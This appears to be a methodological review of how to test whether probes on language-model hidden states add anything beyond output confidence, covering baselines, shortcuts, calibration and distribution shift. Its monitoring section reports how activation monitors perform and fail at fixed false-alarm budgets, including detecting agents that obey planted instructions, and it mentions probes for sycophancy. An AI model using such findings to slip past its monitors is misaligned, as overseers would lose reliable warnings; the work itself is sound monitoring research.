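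Weakening the baseline by removing the generation signals had a much larger effect. Qwen's multiple-choice baseline dropped from 0.820 to 0.568, and the gain from hidden states rose from 0.029 to 0.257. But the full model fell from 0.849 to 0.825, so anyone judging detectors by the gain alone would have picked the worse one.

Strengthening the baseline, by contrast, reduced the gain from 0.060 to 0.039 (0.026 to 0.052). The original baseline included only the text of the selected option, although Llama usually explained its choice, in a median of 886 characters. Adding the full response raised the baseline's performance by 0.022 and the full model's by 0.001.

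This remaining gain is good evidence that the probe adds something beyond the outputs Li and colleagues included. However, the multiple-choice baseline had no P(True) score, and including one might have reduced the gain further. For Qwen, the generation signals alone reached 0.826, slightly above the five-block baseline, so the gain was 0.023 over the best block, compared with 0.029 over the five-block baseline.

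### A gain without new information

A readout can improve a classifier even if it contains no information beyond what is in the output. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. An output score $O$ takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often. The network is right with probability 0.73 when $O$ is −1 or 1, and 0.50 when $O$ is 0. The readout is $R = O^2$, so $O$ determines $R$.

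A logistic regression on $O$ alone can only give predictions that steadily rise or fall with the score. Neither helps here because both ends are equally reliable, so the best fit predicts 0.65 every time. Adding $R$ lets the regression give the right probability for each value, which lowers log loss by 0.026 nats, and this gain remains even with unlimited data. The same could happen in a yes/no task if a researcher used the signed logit margin to predict whether the network's answer is correct. A probe that recovered the size of the margin would seem to add information, but adding the absolute margin to the baseline would remove the gain.

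The fitting procedure can also create a false gain. Liang and colleagues kept the real outputs and internal routing signals of six image classifiers; the routing signals record how information passes through the network. They replaced the correctness labels with random draws whose probabilities depended only on output confidence, so the routing signals carried no further information about the labels. A small neural network still showed a gain from routing in 308 of 600 tests.

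Early stopping caused the false gains. The software kept the version of each classifier with the best validation accuracy, but the comparison used probability scores such as log loss. Two versions can make the same yes/no predictions with very different probabilities. Training tended to stop too early for the classifier without routing. In a controlled comparison, choosing the version by log loss reduced the number of tests with false gains from 50 of 120 to none.

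Researchers can run a similar check by drawing artificial labels from the baseline's predicted probabilities and repeating the comparison. If the readout still consistently shows a gain, that gain comes from the procedure. To test whether the comparison can detect a real gain, they can use labels to which the readout makes a small real contribution. The repaired method missed an added signal of about 0.005 nats in all 40 trials, so finding no gain can mean that the test was too weak. A permutation test that reassigned routing signals among images with similar outputs detected the same signal in 21 of the 40.

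### Partial rank correlation

The second method removes output confidence from both the readout and the target, then measures whether what remains is correlated. It suits a graded target, such as the loss on each token, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The steps are:

1. Replace the readout's scores, the target and the output scores with their ranks.
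2. Predict the readout's ranks from the output scores' ranks by linear regression, and keep the residuals (actual minus predicted).
3. Do the same for the target's ranks.
4. Correlate the two sets of residuals.

With a single output score $z$, the result for a readout $x$ and a target $y$ is

$$\rho_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{\rho_{xy} - \rho_{xz}\,\rho_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{xz}^2)(1-\rho_{yz}^2)}}$$

where each $\rho$ on the right is an ordinary rank correlation. Here is an example with five tokens, ranked from the one the model was most confident about to the one it was least confident about:

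| Uncertainty rank | Loss rank | Probe rank | Loss residual | Probe residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | −1.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The probe, the loss and uncertainty have a rank correlation of 0.70 with one another. Controlling for uncertainty lowers the correlation between the probe and the loss to (0.70 − 0.49)/0.51, or 0.41.

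Controlling for uncertainty can raise a probe's correlation with loss, so the 41% drop from 0.70 to 0.41 isn't the share of the probe's information that came from confidence. If the probe had a correlation of 0.40 with loss and none with uncertainty, the partial correlation would be 0.56, and the "share removed" would be negative. The correlation rises because the control removes the part of the loss that uncertainty explains, and the probe's contribution is a larger share of what remains.

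### How much of a probe is confidence?

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, applied this method to token loss on Wikipedia text. Carmichael first fit a regression to predict each token's loss from maximum softmax probability and the activation norm (the length of the hidden-state vector), then labeled tokens 1 if their loss was higher than predicted and 0 otherwise. Carmichael trained a linear probe on a middle layer to predict these labels and measured the partial rank correlation between the probe's scores and the actual loss.

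| Controls | GPT-2 (124M) | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Activation norm | 0.514 | 0.646 | 0.212 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Both | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| Both, plus entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

On GPT-2, softmax confidence accounts for the whole fall in correlation from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models from six families, controlling for confidence and norm reduced the correlation by an average of 60.3% (range 43.8% to 75.8%). This is strong evidence that the uncontrolled correlation overstates what such a probe adds. For the reason above, though, the percentage can't be reliably read as a share of the probe's information. In Pythia 410M, controlling for the norm alone raised the correlation.

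The average also depends on which output scores the control includes. Adding entropy to the control more than halved what remained in Qwen, bringing the total reduction to 84%. Carmichael uses the 60.3% figure from the weaker control, which omits entropy.

The strength of the remaining signal varied a lot between models. At 3 billion parameters, the partial correlation was 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.091 for Llama 3.2. Among the Pythia models, which share most of their training procedure, runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads scored about 0.10, while six other configurations scored between 0.21 and 0.38. This comparison can't separate the effects of depth and head count, because no other model in the suite had either 24 layers or 16 heads. One of the weak models reached 0.314 early in training, then fell to 0.106 even as its predictions improved. A result about incremental value in one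 model may therefore not apply to another.

### The final-layer control

Confidence, norm and entropy summarise only part of the output. Carmichael therefore trained a small neural network to predict token loss from the final hidden state, which determines all the logits, and added its predictions to the confidence and norm controls. This lowered the partial correlation on GPT-2 from 0.288 to 0.140. In a test on Qwen 2.5 7B, widening the network from 64 to 512 units made little difference.

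The remaining correlation of 0.140 suggests that the middle layer has usable information that the final-layer network didn't recover, though that information may still be present in the output. A partial correlation removes only what its controls measure, so an imperfect predictor leaves some shared information behind. The network was also trained to predict the raw loss, while the probe was trained to predict whether the loss was higher than confidence implied. Training the network on the probe's labels would give a closer comparison.

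### The circularity objection

The procedure removes confidence when it defines the labels and again when it evaluates the probe. One might object that a positive result is built into the method. Carmichael answers with six checks, reported here as partial correlations:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Fit the regression that defines the labels on separate documents | Changed by at most 0.017 in four models |
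| Replace the probe with hand-designed activation statistics | −0.110 to −0.002 on GPT-2 |
| Apply the same procedure to Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 |
| Train the probe on general web text | −0.029 on Qwen 2.5 7B |
| Use random, untrained probes | −0.055 to 0.023 across 14 models |
| Shuffle the training labels | 0.014 on average, against 0.292 with the real labels |

Together, these results make it unlikely that the procedure produces a good score regardless of what the activations contain. The web-text result could also mean that the training method is fragile. Probes trained on Wikipedia kept 45% to 75% of their signal when tested on web text, yet training on web text failed for most models.

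None of the six checks directly tests whether the regression removed all the effect of confidence. If loss rises with uncertainty along a curve, a straight-line fit will be too low at some levels of confidence and too high at others. The labels would then still depend on confidence, and the probe could learn that dependence. Carmichael tested for this separately by replacing the linear control with a small neural network that predicted loss from confidence and norm. The partial correlation on GPT-2 was 0.319, slightly higher than with the linear control. A curved relation with confidence therefore doesn't explain the signal, although the entropy result shows that other features of the output explain some of it.

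### One error in eight

As a practical test, Carmichael applied the Wikipedia-trained probes to three question-answering tasks without further training. He flagged the 20% of answers with the most suspicious probe scores and, separately, the 20% with the lowest softmax confidence. In seven of nine combinations of model and task, the probe but not softmax confidence flagged between 10.9% and 13.4% of errors. In the other two, both with Phi-3 Mini, the figures were 6.6% and 4.1%.

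This is about one in eight of all errors, including those that confidence monitoring caught. The abstract incorrectly describes it as a share of the confident errors that confidence monitoring misses.

A monitor that flags answers at random would also catch some errors that confidence misses. If confidence catches a share $c$ of errors, randomly flagging 20% of answers should catch another $0.2(1-c)$, or 13% when $c$ is 35%. In the seven better cases, the probe beats random flagging only if confidence catches more than about 33% to 46% of errors, depending on the case. Carmichael did not calculate what random flagging would catch on these tasks. For GPT-2 on ordinary text, where an error meant a token with above-median loss, the probe caught 14.9% and a random monitor would catch 13.0%.

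The two monitors together can also flag up to 40% of answers, twice as many as confidence alone. A fair test would let confidence alone flag as many answers as the pair, then compare how many errors each approach found. Confidence was more precise than the probe at every flag rate tested, so by flagging more answers it might find some of the errors that only the probe had caught. On TruthfulQA's confidently wrong answers, where a second monitor would be most useful, the probe had AUROCs of 0.499, 0.556 and 0.568 on the three models.

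## Ruling out shortcuts in answers, labels and test data

A probe can outperform a softmax baseline in a fair test without revealing any hidden knowledge. The probe learns to use whatever in the hidden state predicts the label, which may include the answer's length, its format or how hard the question looks. The softmax output isn't fitted to use those cues, so the probe can do better by using information that is visible in the text. To check for this, a researcher can train a classifier on the text alone, using the same labels, and test it on the same items as the probe.

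### Reading the visible answer

Villuri and colleagues used one-word verdicts in their logic experiments because an earlier design had failed this check. In that design, models wrote the conclusions themselves, and probes on their hidden states predicted which conclusions were correct. A second classifier used ten features of the written answer, such as its length, format and completeness. These are the AUROCs in transfer tests:

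| How the answers were graded | Ten text features | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword overlap | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Language-model judges, strict standard, 4B model | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Language-model judges, lenient standard, 4B model | 0.970 | 0.837 |

The text features matched the probe under keyword grading and beat it by about 13 points under the judges' grading. Combining features added nothing. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so a reader who knew no logic could spot many of the errors.

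This doesn't show that the hidden states contained less information than the ten features. The strict standard cut the share of correct answers from 15.7% to 5.5%, which left few examples for fitting a probe with many weights. Villuri and colleagues conclude only that this kind of experiment can't establish hidden knowledge, because the visible answer already explains the probe's success.

Length is the easiest cue to test. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length statistics often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors of hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Incorrect answers from the model Mistral tended to be longer, but many errors in the logic experiment were fragments. A length baseline should therefore learn from training data whether long answers are more or less likely to be right.

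Another way to check whether a probe relies on answer length is to compare only answers of similar length. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), length alone achieved an AUROC of 0.664 and a probe achieved 0.894. Comparing only answers in the same tenth of the length distribution lowered the probe's AUROC only to 0.881, so length explains little of its success.

Differences in wording can explain much of a probe's performance. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared probes for flattering or overly agreeable responses with a classifier based on TF-IDF, which counts words and gives rare ones more weight. For Gemma-3-12B, the classifier scored 0.97 on factual prompts and 0.91 on opinion prompts, within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe. For Llama-3.1-8B, it trailed the probe by 0.03 to 0.08. Even that larger gap is weak evidence that the probe found information beyond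 the text, because TF-IDF mostly ignores word order and a better text classifier might close the gap.

A second language model makes a much stronger text baseline. The probe in *Grounding Probes* uses the hidden states of an observer model that did not write the response. In control experiments, using the observer's states instead of the writer's own lowered AUROC by roughly 0.02. If a study claims that a model's states contain something special about its own answers, a probe on those states should beat a probe on the states of an observer given the same text.

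### Labels that depend on wording

Keyword grading marks an answer correct if it shares enough words with a reference answer. Long answers contain more words, so they are more likely to pass. A probe that measures only length will then appear to predict correctness.

Suppose half of a model's answers are long, half are short, and 20% of each group are right. A grader passes every right answer, but also 50% of the wrong long answers and 10% of the wrong short ones. It therefore marks 60% of long answers and 28% of short answers as correct. Length then predicts the grader's labels with an AUROC of 0.66, even though it predicts true correctness no better than chance (0.50).

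Testing on a new topic won't expose the error if the same grader marks the new answers, because answer length affects its verdicts there too. Villuri and colleagues found that signals created by keyword labels survived their transfer tests.

The same problem can make an output score look better or worse than it is. A grader that rates long answers higher puts sequence likelihood, which is higher for short ones, at a disadvantage. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) found length biases in both confidence scores and grading methods, and the ranking of the confidence scores changed with the grader. A probe's lead over softmax could therefore come from the choice of grader.

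Exact labels, such as the results of running a program, avoid much of this. Where exact labels aren't available, researchers can check a sample by hand and repeat the comparison with a second grader. The two language-model judges in the logic experiment agreed on 99% to 100% of answers, but that doesn't show their labels were correct, because two models can make the same mistake.

### Supplied answers

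A worse problem arises when the prompt contains the correct answer, because a probe on the hidden states can then succeed by comparing the response with that answer.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 methods for detecting hallucinations on six data sets and twelve models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. It reports that prompts in four of the data sets, including HaluEval, contained both a correct and a hallucinated answer. Its text control, which uses no language model, measures how similar the hallucinated answer's words are to the reference answer's. The control reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval.

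These are some of their results for Llama-3.3-70B on HaluEval:

| Method | Reads hidden states | Learns from labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | no | no | 0.49 |
| P(True) | no | no | 0.55 |
| Classifier on log-probability statistics | no | yes | 0.87 |
| DRIFT, a probe on changes between layers | yes | yes | 0.96 |
| DRIFT, when the model writes its own responses | yes | yes | 0.62 |

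DRIFT scores 0.41 higher than P(True), but only 0.09 higher than the classifier trained on log-probabilities. Removing the supplied answers lowers DRIFT's score by 0.34.

The exact size of that drop is uncertain because the paper's figures disagree. It gives DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval as 0.96 in the main results, 0.91 in a table of checks and 0.64 in a comparison across data sets. The text control also uses the reference answer, which a normal reader lacks. Its high score is still relevant because the prompt gave the model that answer too. A more direct control would be a classifier trained on the full prompt text.

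Leakage doesn't explain every success. On HaluBench, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu classify as free of supplied answers, DRIFT scored 0.915, compared with 0.77 for the text control and 0.60 for P(True). But on RAGTruth, a data set of responses based on retrieved documents, DRIFT scored 0.47, no better than chance.

Showing the model a proposed answer is acceptable in itself, since P(True) does the same, but it becomes a flaw when the prompt also reveals which answer is right or when right and wrong answers come from different writers. For example, the detector by Alvi and colleagues could owe part of its 98% on TriviaQA to recognising the style of the small model that wrote the false answers.

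### Prompt length and difficulty

Some probes read the hidden state before the model has written anything, so they can't use the answer's wording, but they can still use features of the question, such as its length. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model 444 programming tasks. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted whether the model's first program would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length in tokens alone gave an AUROC of 0.657.

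Di Cicco then removed length from the activations. For each component $h_j$ of the hidden state, a linear regression on the training tasks predicts the component from the prompt length $L$. The probe then uses only what is left:

$$h_j' = h_j - (a_j + b_j L)$$

The coefficients $a_j$ and $b_j$ come from the training tasks alone, and the same formula applies to the test tasks. With length removed, the probe's AUROC was 0.842.

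The regression removes only linear effects of prompt length, so some components could still encode length nonlinearly. That can't explain the result, because Di Cicco also tried three nonlinear models of prompt length and none exceeded 0.657. The drop of 0.039 is harder to interpret. Longer prompts may describe harder tasks, so removing length could also remove real information about difficulty.

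The study has no baseline for output confidence or for difficulty, even though its tasks were labelled easy, medium or hard. Suppose that a third of the tasks were in each tier and that the model solved 80%, 35% and 5% of them respectively. The overall success rate would be 40%, as it was in the study, and the tier label alone would have an AUROC of 0.85. The real success rates may be less uneven, but the study's AUROC of 0.842 can't count as evidence of hidden knowledge until someone has compared it with a difficulty baseline. In the logic experiment, a classifier using four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the prompt length, beat every probe that read the state before the answer.

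In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tested this more directly. They had two models each write ten programs per problem and used probes to predict which programs would pass. One probe read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before any code existed, and another read it at the end of the program. They computed AUROC over all programs and also over pairs of programs for the same problem, where a probe can't gain from detecting how hard the problem is.

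| Model and position | All programs | Same problem |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, before the program | 0.891 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, after the program | 0.895 | 0.620 |
| gpt-oss-20b, before the program | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| gpt-oss-20b, after the program | 0.864 | 0.781 |

For Qwen, reading the program barely improved the probe's overall AUROC. The probe mainly recognised which problems the model tends to fail. The gpt-oss probe learned much more from the program itself, but its same-problem AUROC fell to 0.623 in a new programming language.

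Recognising problems that the model will fail is still useful for deciding which programs to test, but it may not involve any self-knowledge. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) separates information about the question from information about the model, such as whether it has the knowledge needed to answer. A probe applied before the model answers can use either kind, so a claim about self-knowledge needs a baseline trained on the question alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* counts a probe as evidence of internal information only if it beats both a constant guess and a classifier trained on the prompt text.

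### Choosing the layer

Reporting a probe's best test score across layers inflates that score, and the softmax output has no layers to choose from. If $M_s$ is the probe's score at layer $s$ and $\hat{s}$ is the layer that did best on validation data, the inflation is

$$\pi = \max_s M_s^{\text{test}} - M_{\hat{s}}^{\text{test}}$$

Suppose twelve layers are equally good and each AUROC has a standard error of 0.03. If their errors were independent, the highest AUROC would overstate that layer's true AUROC by an average of 0.049. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9, as they might when neighbouring layers carry similar information, the average overstatement would be 0.015.

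The measured gain from choosing a layer on test scores varies about as much as this suggests. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, studied networks trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Choosing this way added 0.034 to the score on average and 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, it reversed the sign of the gap between the chosen layer and the network's last stage. Some test sets were small, and one had only 159 windows from four people.

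In language models, the inflation is often smaller. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured an average inflation of 0.001 to 0.019 in accuracy, depending on the task. Villuri and colleagues found a difference of at most 0.001, and all 30 of their training rounds for the smallest model chose the same layer. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found no consistent inflation from choosing the number of dimensions the probe uses. An inflation of 0.019 would still be larger than many of the leads probes have over good baselines.

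Nested cross-validation avoids the problem. Di Cicco split the tasks into training and test sets 50 times, and used a further five-way split within each training set to choose the layer and regularisation strength. Di Cicco then fitted the probe on the whole training set and scored it once on the test set. The chosen layer varied (layer 30 was chosen 16 times and layer 29 13 times), but this mattered little because all eight candidate layers performed almost equally well.

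Di Cicco reports an AUROC of 0.881 ± 0.008, where the interval is for the average over random splits of the same 444 tasks. With 178 successes and 266 failures, the uncertainty from the choice of tasks is closer to ±0.035.

### Testing on a different distribution

A trained probe may rely on cues that work only in its training data. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes and tested them on data increasingly unlike their training sets. They scored each probe by how much the average quality of the remaining answers improved as they rejected those the probe rated least certain, with 1 meaning perfect ranking and 0 meaning chance.

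For short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the SAPLMA probe on a middle layer scored 0.63 when its training and test data came from the same source. Sequence likelihood, which needs no training, scored 0.57. The probe's score fell to 0.46 when it was trained on other data sets for the same task but not the one under test, and to between 0.26 and 0.35 when the training and test data differed more. On Gemma-2-9B, the probe scored lower than sequence likelihood (0.58 versus 0.64) even when its training and test data came from the same source.

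Output scores aren't always a safe alternative to a probe. On long answers from Llama, sequence likelihood scored −0.01. The probe scored 0.32 on familiar data but only 0.03 to 0.12 on new data, so neither was useful there. The choice of grader also changed the results. When a language model graded the short answers, the middle-layer probe kept 46% to 81% of its familiar-data score, compared with 41% to 73% under the main grading method.

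Linear probes trained separately on each data set still worked, so the information was still present, but its relation to the hidden states had changed. Failure on new data is therefore evidence against a claim to have found a general signal of correctness, but much weaker evidence against a claim that one data set's labels can be recovered from the activations.

In the programming study, the probe's lead over the output score can quickly disappear. The output score is the probability the model gives to "Yes" when judging whether a program is correct, and the table shows the probe's AUROC minus the output score's AUROC. LiveCodeBench contains algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench contains practical tasks that use software libraries.

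| Training data → test data | Qwen3-Coder-30B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench → LiveCodeBench | +0.029 | +0.070 |
| LiveCodeBench → BigCodeBench | +0.006 | −0.073 |
| BigCodeBench → BigCodeBench | +0.040 | +0.003 |
| BigCodeBench → LiveCodeBench | −0.118 | −0.031 |
| Same programming language | +0.119 | +0.163 |
| Different programming language | +0.035 | +0.002 |

The probe led in all six comparisons on familiar data. On unfamiliar data it lost three times, and neither of its leads across programming languages was statistically significant.

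Some probes keep their advantage over output confidence when the test data changes. A probe predicting whether gpt-oss's own verdict on a program was right still scored 0.132 higher than output confidence in new programming languages. In *Legible Failures* (2026), frozen probes for errors in matching items within a prompt kept an average advantage of 0.100 over the model's confidence (95% interval 0.065 to 0.136) across new vocabulary, new distracting text and new amounts of interference. The advantage was positive for all six models under each change.

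Even a probe that transfers may not be tracking correctness. In Lu's experiments, directions fitted to correctness labels tended to track the model's judgement of its own answers when applied to a new subject, even after Lu controlled for answer likelihood and length.

A change in the test data can also affect calibration. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) studied models that choose the better of two responses. They trained linear probes to estimate the probability that a judge's choice was right and compared them with the confidence the judge stated in words. For all six dense judges (those that use all their weights for every token), the probes were better calibrated than the stated confidence on one new data set, JudgeBench, but worse on another, RewardBench.

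Differences in the judges' accuracy between the data sets may explain this. One judge, J1-Llama-8B, was right 54.9% of the time on JudgeBench and 84.4% on RewardBench. If it had always stated 84% confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy would have been 0.29 on JudgeBench and 0.004 on RewardBench. The measured calibration errors were 0.263 and 0.007. Stated confidence could therefore appear very well calibrated on RewardBench without distinguishing right choices from wrong ones. The probe was underconfident on RewardBench, the easier data set.

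A separate test on JudgeBench compares the probe with softmax, which these calibration results don't do. For Qwen-32B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.712, against 0.515 for maximum softmax probability and 0.692 for stated confidence, a number the judge writes in its reply. The probe's lead was 0.197 over softmax but only 0.020 over stated confidence.

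## Reporting a readout's advantage

Papers on probes mostly claim one of four advantages: the model encodes more information than its output shows, the probe is better calibrated, the probe is a useful monitor, or the probe uses less compute or gives a result earlier than the alternatives. Each claim needs a different comparison, and a result that supports one may be irrelevant to the others.

### "The model knows more than its output shows"

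Claiming that a learned readout has an advantage requires comparing it with the strongest output score the researcher can build. Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe with three output scores, and its advantage was statistically significant in every case.

For questions with a fixed list of answers, *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) describes a stricter design. The baseline is a predictor of correctness fitted to 24 features of the answer-choice scores. The full predictor adds every component of a middle hidden state and the final one. Both are fitted on the same questions. The study makes 32 comparisons and widens its intervals so that all 32 should contain the true differences about 95% of the time. With ordinary 95% intervals, one or two of the 32 would probably miss the true difference.

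### "The probe is better calibrated"

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about future events, such as which court will hold a hearing. The main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, reasons in writing, then gives an answer and a probability that the answer is correct. A probe estimates the same probability from the hidden states at layer 21.

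On 3,020 forecasts, the expected calibration error was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for stated confidence. To compute this error, one sorts forecasts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. The Type-2 AUROCs were nearly identical, at 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for stated confidence.

On these forecasts, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones as well as the probe did, although the title suggests that the activations contain information missing from the model's output. The only problem was that the stated confidence was too high. Forecasts with a stated confidence of about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at about 75% were right 44% of the time. Anyone with these figures could replace 93% with 70% and 75% with 44% without access to the activations.

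A fair test would make that correction before comparing the two. The probe learned to produce probabilities from tens of thousands of labelled forecasts, but Sarfati and colleagues used the stated probabilities as the model wrote them. A common correction, Platt scaling, changes a stated confidence $c$ to

$$\hat c = \sigma\!\left(a \log\frac{c}{1-c} + b\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the researcher fits $a$ and $b$ on labelled data. If $a$ is positive, the ranking stays the same. It was positive in all 22 combinations of model and task in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026).

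*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) used Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, to reduce the calibration error of Llama-3.2-3B's stated confidence from 0.568 to 0.008 on one set of questions, fitting on half the answers and testing on the other half. The forecasting results therefore support the claim that the probe is better calibrated than uncorrected stated confidence, but they don't show that it would still be better calibrated if the stated confidence were corrected.

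The forecasting experiments also had no baseline built from token probabilities. Sarfati and colleagues included both missing controls only in a separate test on competition mathematics, which used 580 solutions from each of two versions of Qwen3-8B. They trained the probes on easier problems.

| Measure | Ordinary version | Version trained to state calibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, probe | 0.083 | 0.143 |
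| Calibration error, best output score | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| Type-2 AUROC, probe | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Type-2 AUROC, token probabilities | 0.752 | 0.865 |

The probe ranked solutions better on both versions, but corrected stated confidence was better calibrated than the probe on the second. The ordinary version didn't state its confidence, so the comparison there showed only that the probe was better calibrated than corrected token probabilities.

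Calibration error should also be reported with a second measure, because it can be near zero for a forecaster that gives every answer the same probability. The Brier score penalises such forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0).

The choice of measure can change which readout performs best. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared two probes with four output scores on answers from Qwen3.5-9B. Before Platt scaling, a small neural-network probe had the lowest calibration error, 0.125, just ahead of an output score at 0.130. After scaling, an output score had the lowest calibration error, but a linear probe still had the best Brier score.

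Combining data sets can make a corrected score look better calibrated than it is. For three other models, Shi and colleagues fitted corrections on several data sets together. This reduced the overall calibration error of the output scores to between 0.04 and 0.09, but the error within individual data sets was still 0.14 to 0.18. Overconfidence on one data set can cancel underconfidence on another in the combined figure, but someone who uses the model for only one kind of question gets the larger error.

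### "The probe is a useful monitor"

A monitor raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold, and people can investigate only a limited number of false alarms. A paper claiming that a probe improves monitoring should therefore report detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate, with and without the probe. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) measured these rates on several tasks. The baselines used the visible text and, for the last two tasks below, predictions from a larger language model.

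| Task | Monitor | AUROC | Detected, 5% budget | Detected, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot high-stakes messages | Text | 0.940 | 37.8% | 66.6% |
| | Text and activations | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% |
| Predict refusals | Text | 0.899 | 61.3% | 74.1% |
| | Text and activations | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% |
| Predict obedience to planted instructions | Text | 0.786 | 5.3% | 57.9% |
| | Text and activations | 0.799 | 2.6% | 57.9% |

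An AUROC gap doesn't reliably predict how much a probe will add to a monitor. On high-stakes messages, adding activations raised AUROC by only 0.018 but raised detection at the 5% budget by 26 points (95% interval 15 to 43). On planted instructions, it raised AUROC by 0.013 and didn't improve detection. Another probe on that task had an AUROC of 0.922 for individual attempts, yet at the 5% budget it detected none of the 38 cases in which an agent obeyed the instructions.

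The false-alarm budget is also only a target, so a paper should report the rate measured on the test data. Gao chose each threshold on separate calibration data, and for planted instructions, thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate gave 19% to 20% on the test data.

The report should also define what counts as one case. If a monitor checks ten steps of a harmless task and has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each, independently, it will interrupt about 40% of harmless tasks. The calibration data must also consist of whole tasks, and there must be enough of them. If the threshold is set at the highest score among $m$ harmless tasks, the true false-alarm rate is above 5% only if all $m$ scores come from the lowest 95% of the distribution, which has a probability of $0.95^m$. Keeping that probability below 5% takes at least 59 tasks. Gao had only 23 harmless tasks for a fourth benchmark and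 so set no threshold, although the probe's AUROC was 0.874.

### "The probe is cheaper or earlier"

A probe can be worth using even if it is less accurate than the alternative. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) compared probes on Llama-3.3-70B with language models that classified the same messages. The probes had AUROCs similar to those of medium-sized language models and used about a millionth of the compute. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes messages and the best language model 55%. Running the probe first and sending a language model only the messages with the least certain probe scores worked better than either method alone with the same compute.

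How much compute a probe saves depends on what it replaces. Llama had already computed the activations to answer the user, so the probe added very little work, whereas a separate classifier has to process the whole message again. Maximum softmax probability comes from the same forward pass as the activations, so a probe saves no meaningful compute over it. A probe can use much less compute than P(True), which needs a second prompt, or than a score that samples several answers.

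A probe claimed to give an earlier warning should be compared with a baseline available at the same moment. Probes on Eternis-Forecaster reached an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, but output scores can also be obtained before reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter version of the model answer immediately, then used the probabilities of its candidate answers, with no hidden states, to decide which questions needed reasoning. This saved 30% to 47% of the generated tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy.

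### When softmax is the wrong control

Softmax is a poor control when the model wasn't asked to output the property being read out. When a chatbot replies to a message about chest pain, its probabilities are for the words of the reply and don't directly measure how serious the message is. McKenzie and colleagues used two substitutes. They compared the probabilities that a language model gave to two continuations of each message, one calling it high-stakes and the other low-stakes. They also fine-tuned text classifiers on the probes' training labels. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B had a higher AUROC than the probes, while a fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B had a lower one.

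A fitted output score is still worth including in such a comparison. In *Confidence Without Cause*, the model was not asked whether irrelevant details would affect its confidence, but the fitted entropy score predicted this with an AUROC of 0.727. A classifier that read the model's written reasoning reached 0.599, and a language-model judge reached 0.480.

In long free text, the probability of a whole passage is a poor guide to whether a single name in it is wrong. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports large advantages for a linear probe on such text. For Llama-3.3-70B, the probe's AUROC was 0.894, against 0.739 for token entropy, and at a 10% false-alarm rate it found 70% of errors, against 37% for entropy. However, the entropy score was not trained. A better control would score each factual claim separately or train a classifier on the same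 passages and labels.

Subhnil and colleagues trained such a classifier for long mathematical solutions, and their probe only slightly outperformed it. Adding the probe's score to the text features still improved AUROC. A claim that a probe can locate an error needs its own baseline. For the smaller of their two models, they trained a probe to find the step after which a solution could no longer be rescued. In ten training runs, the probe never beat a rule that guessed a late step from the solution's length.

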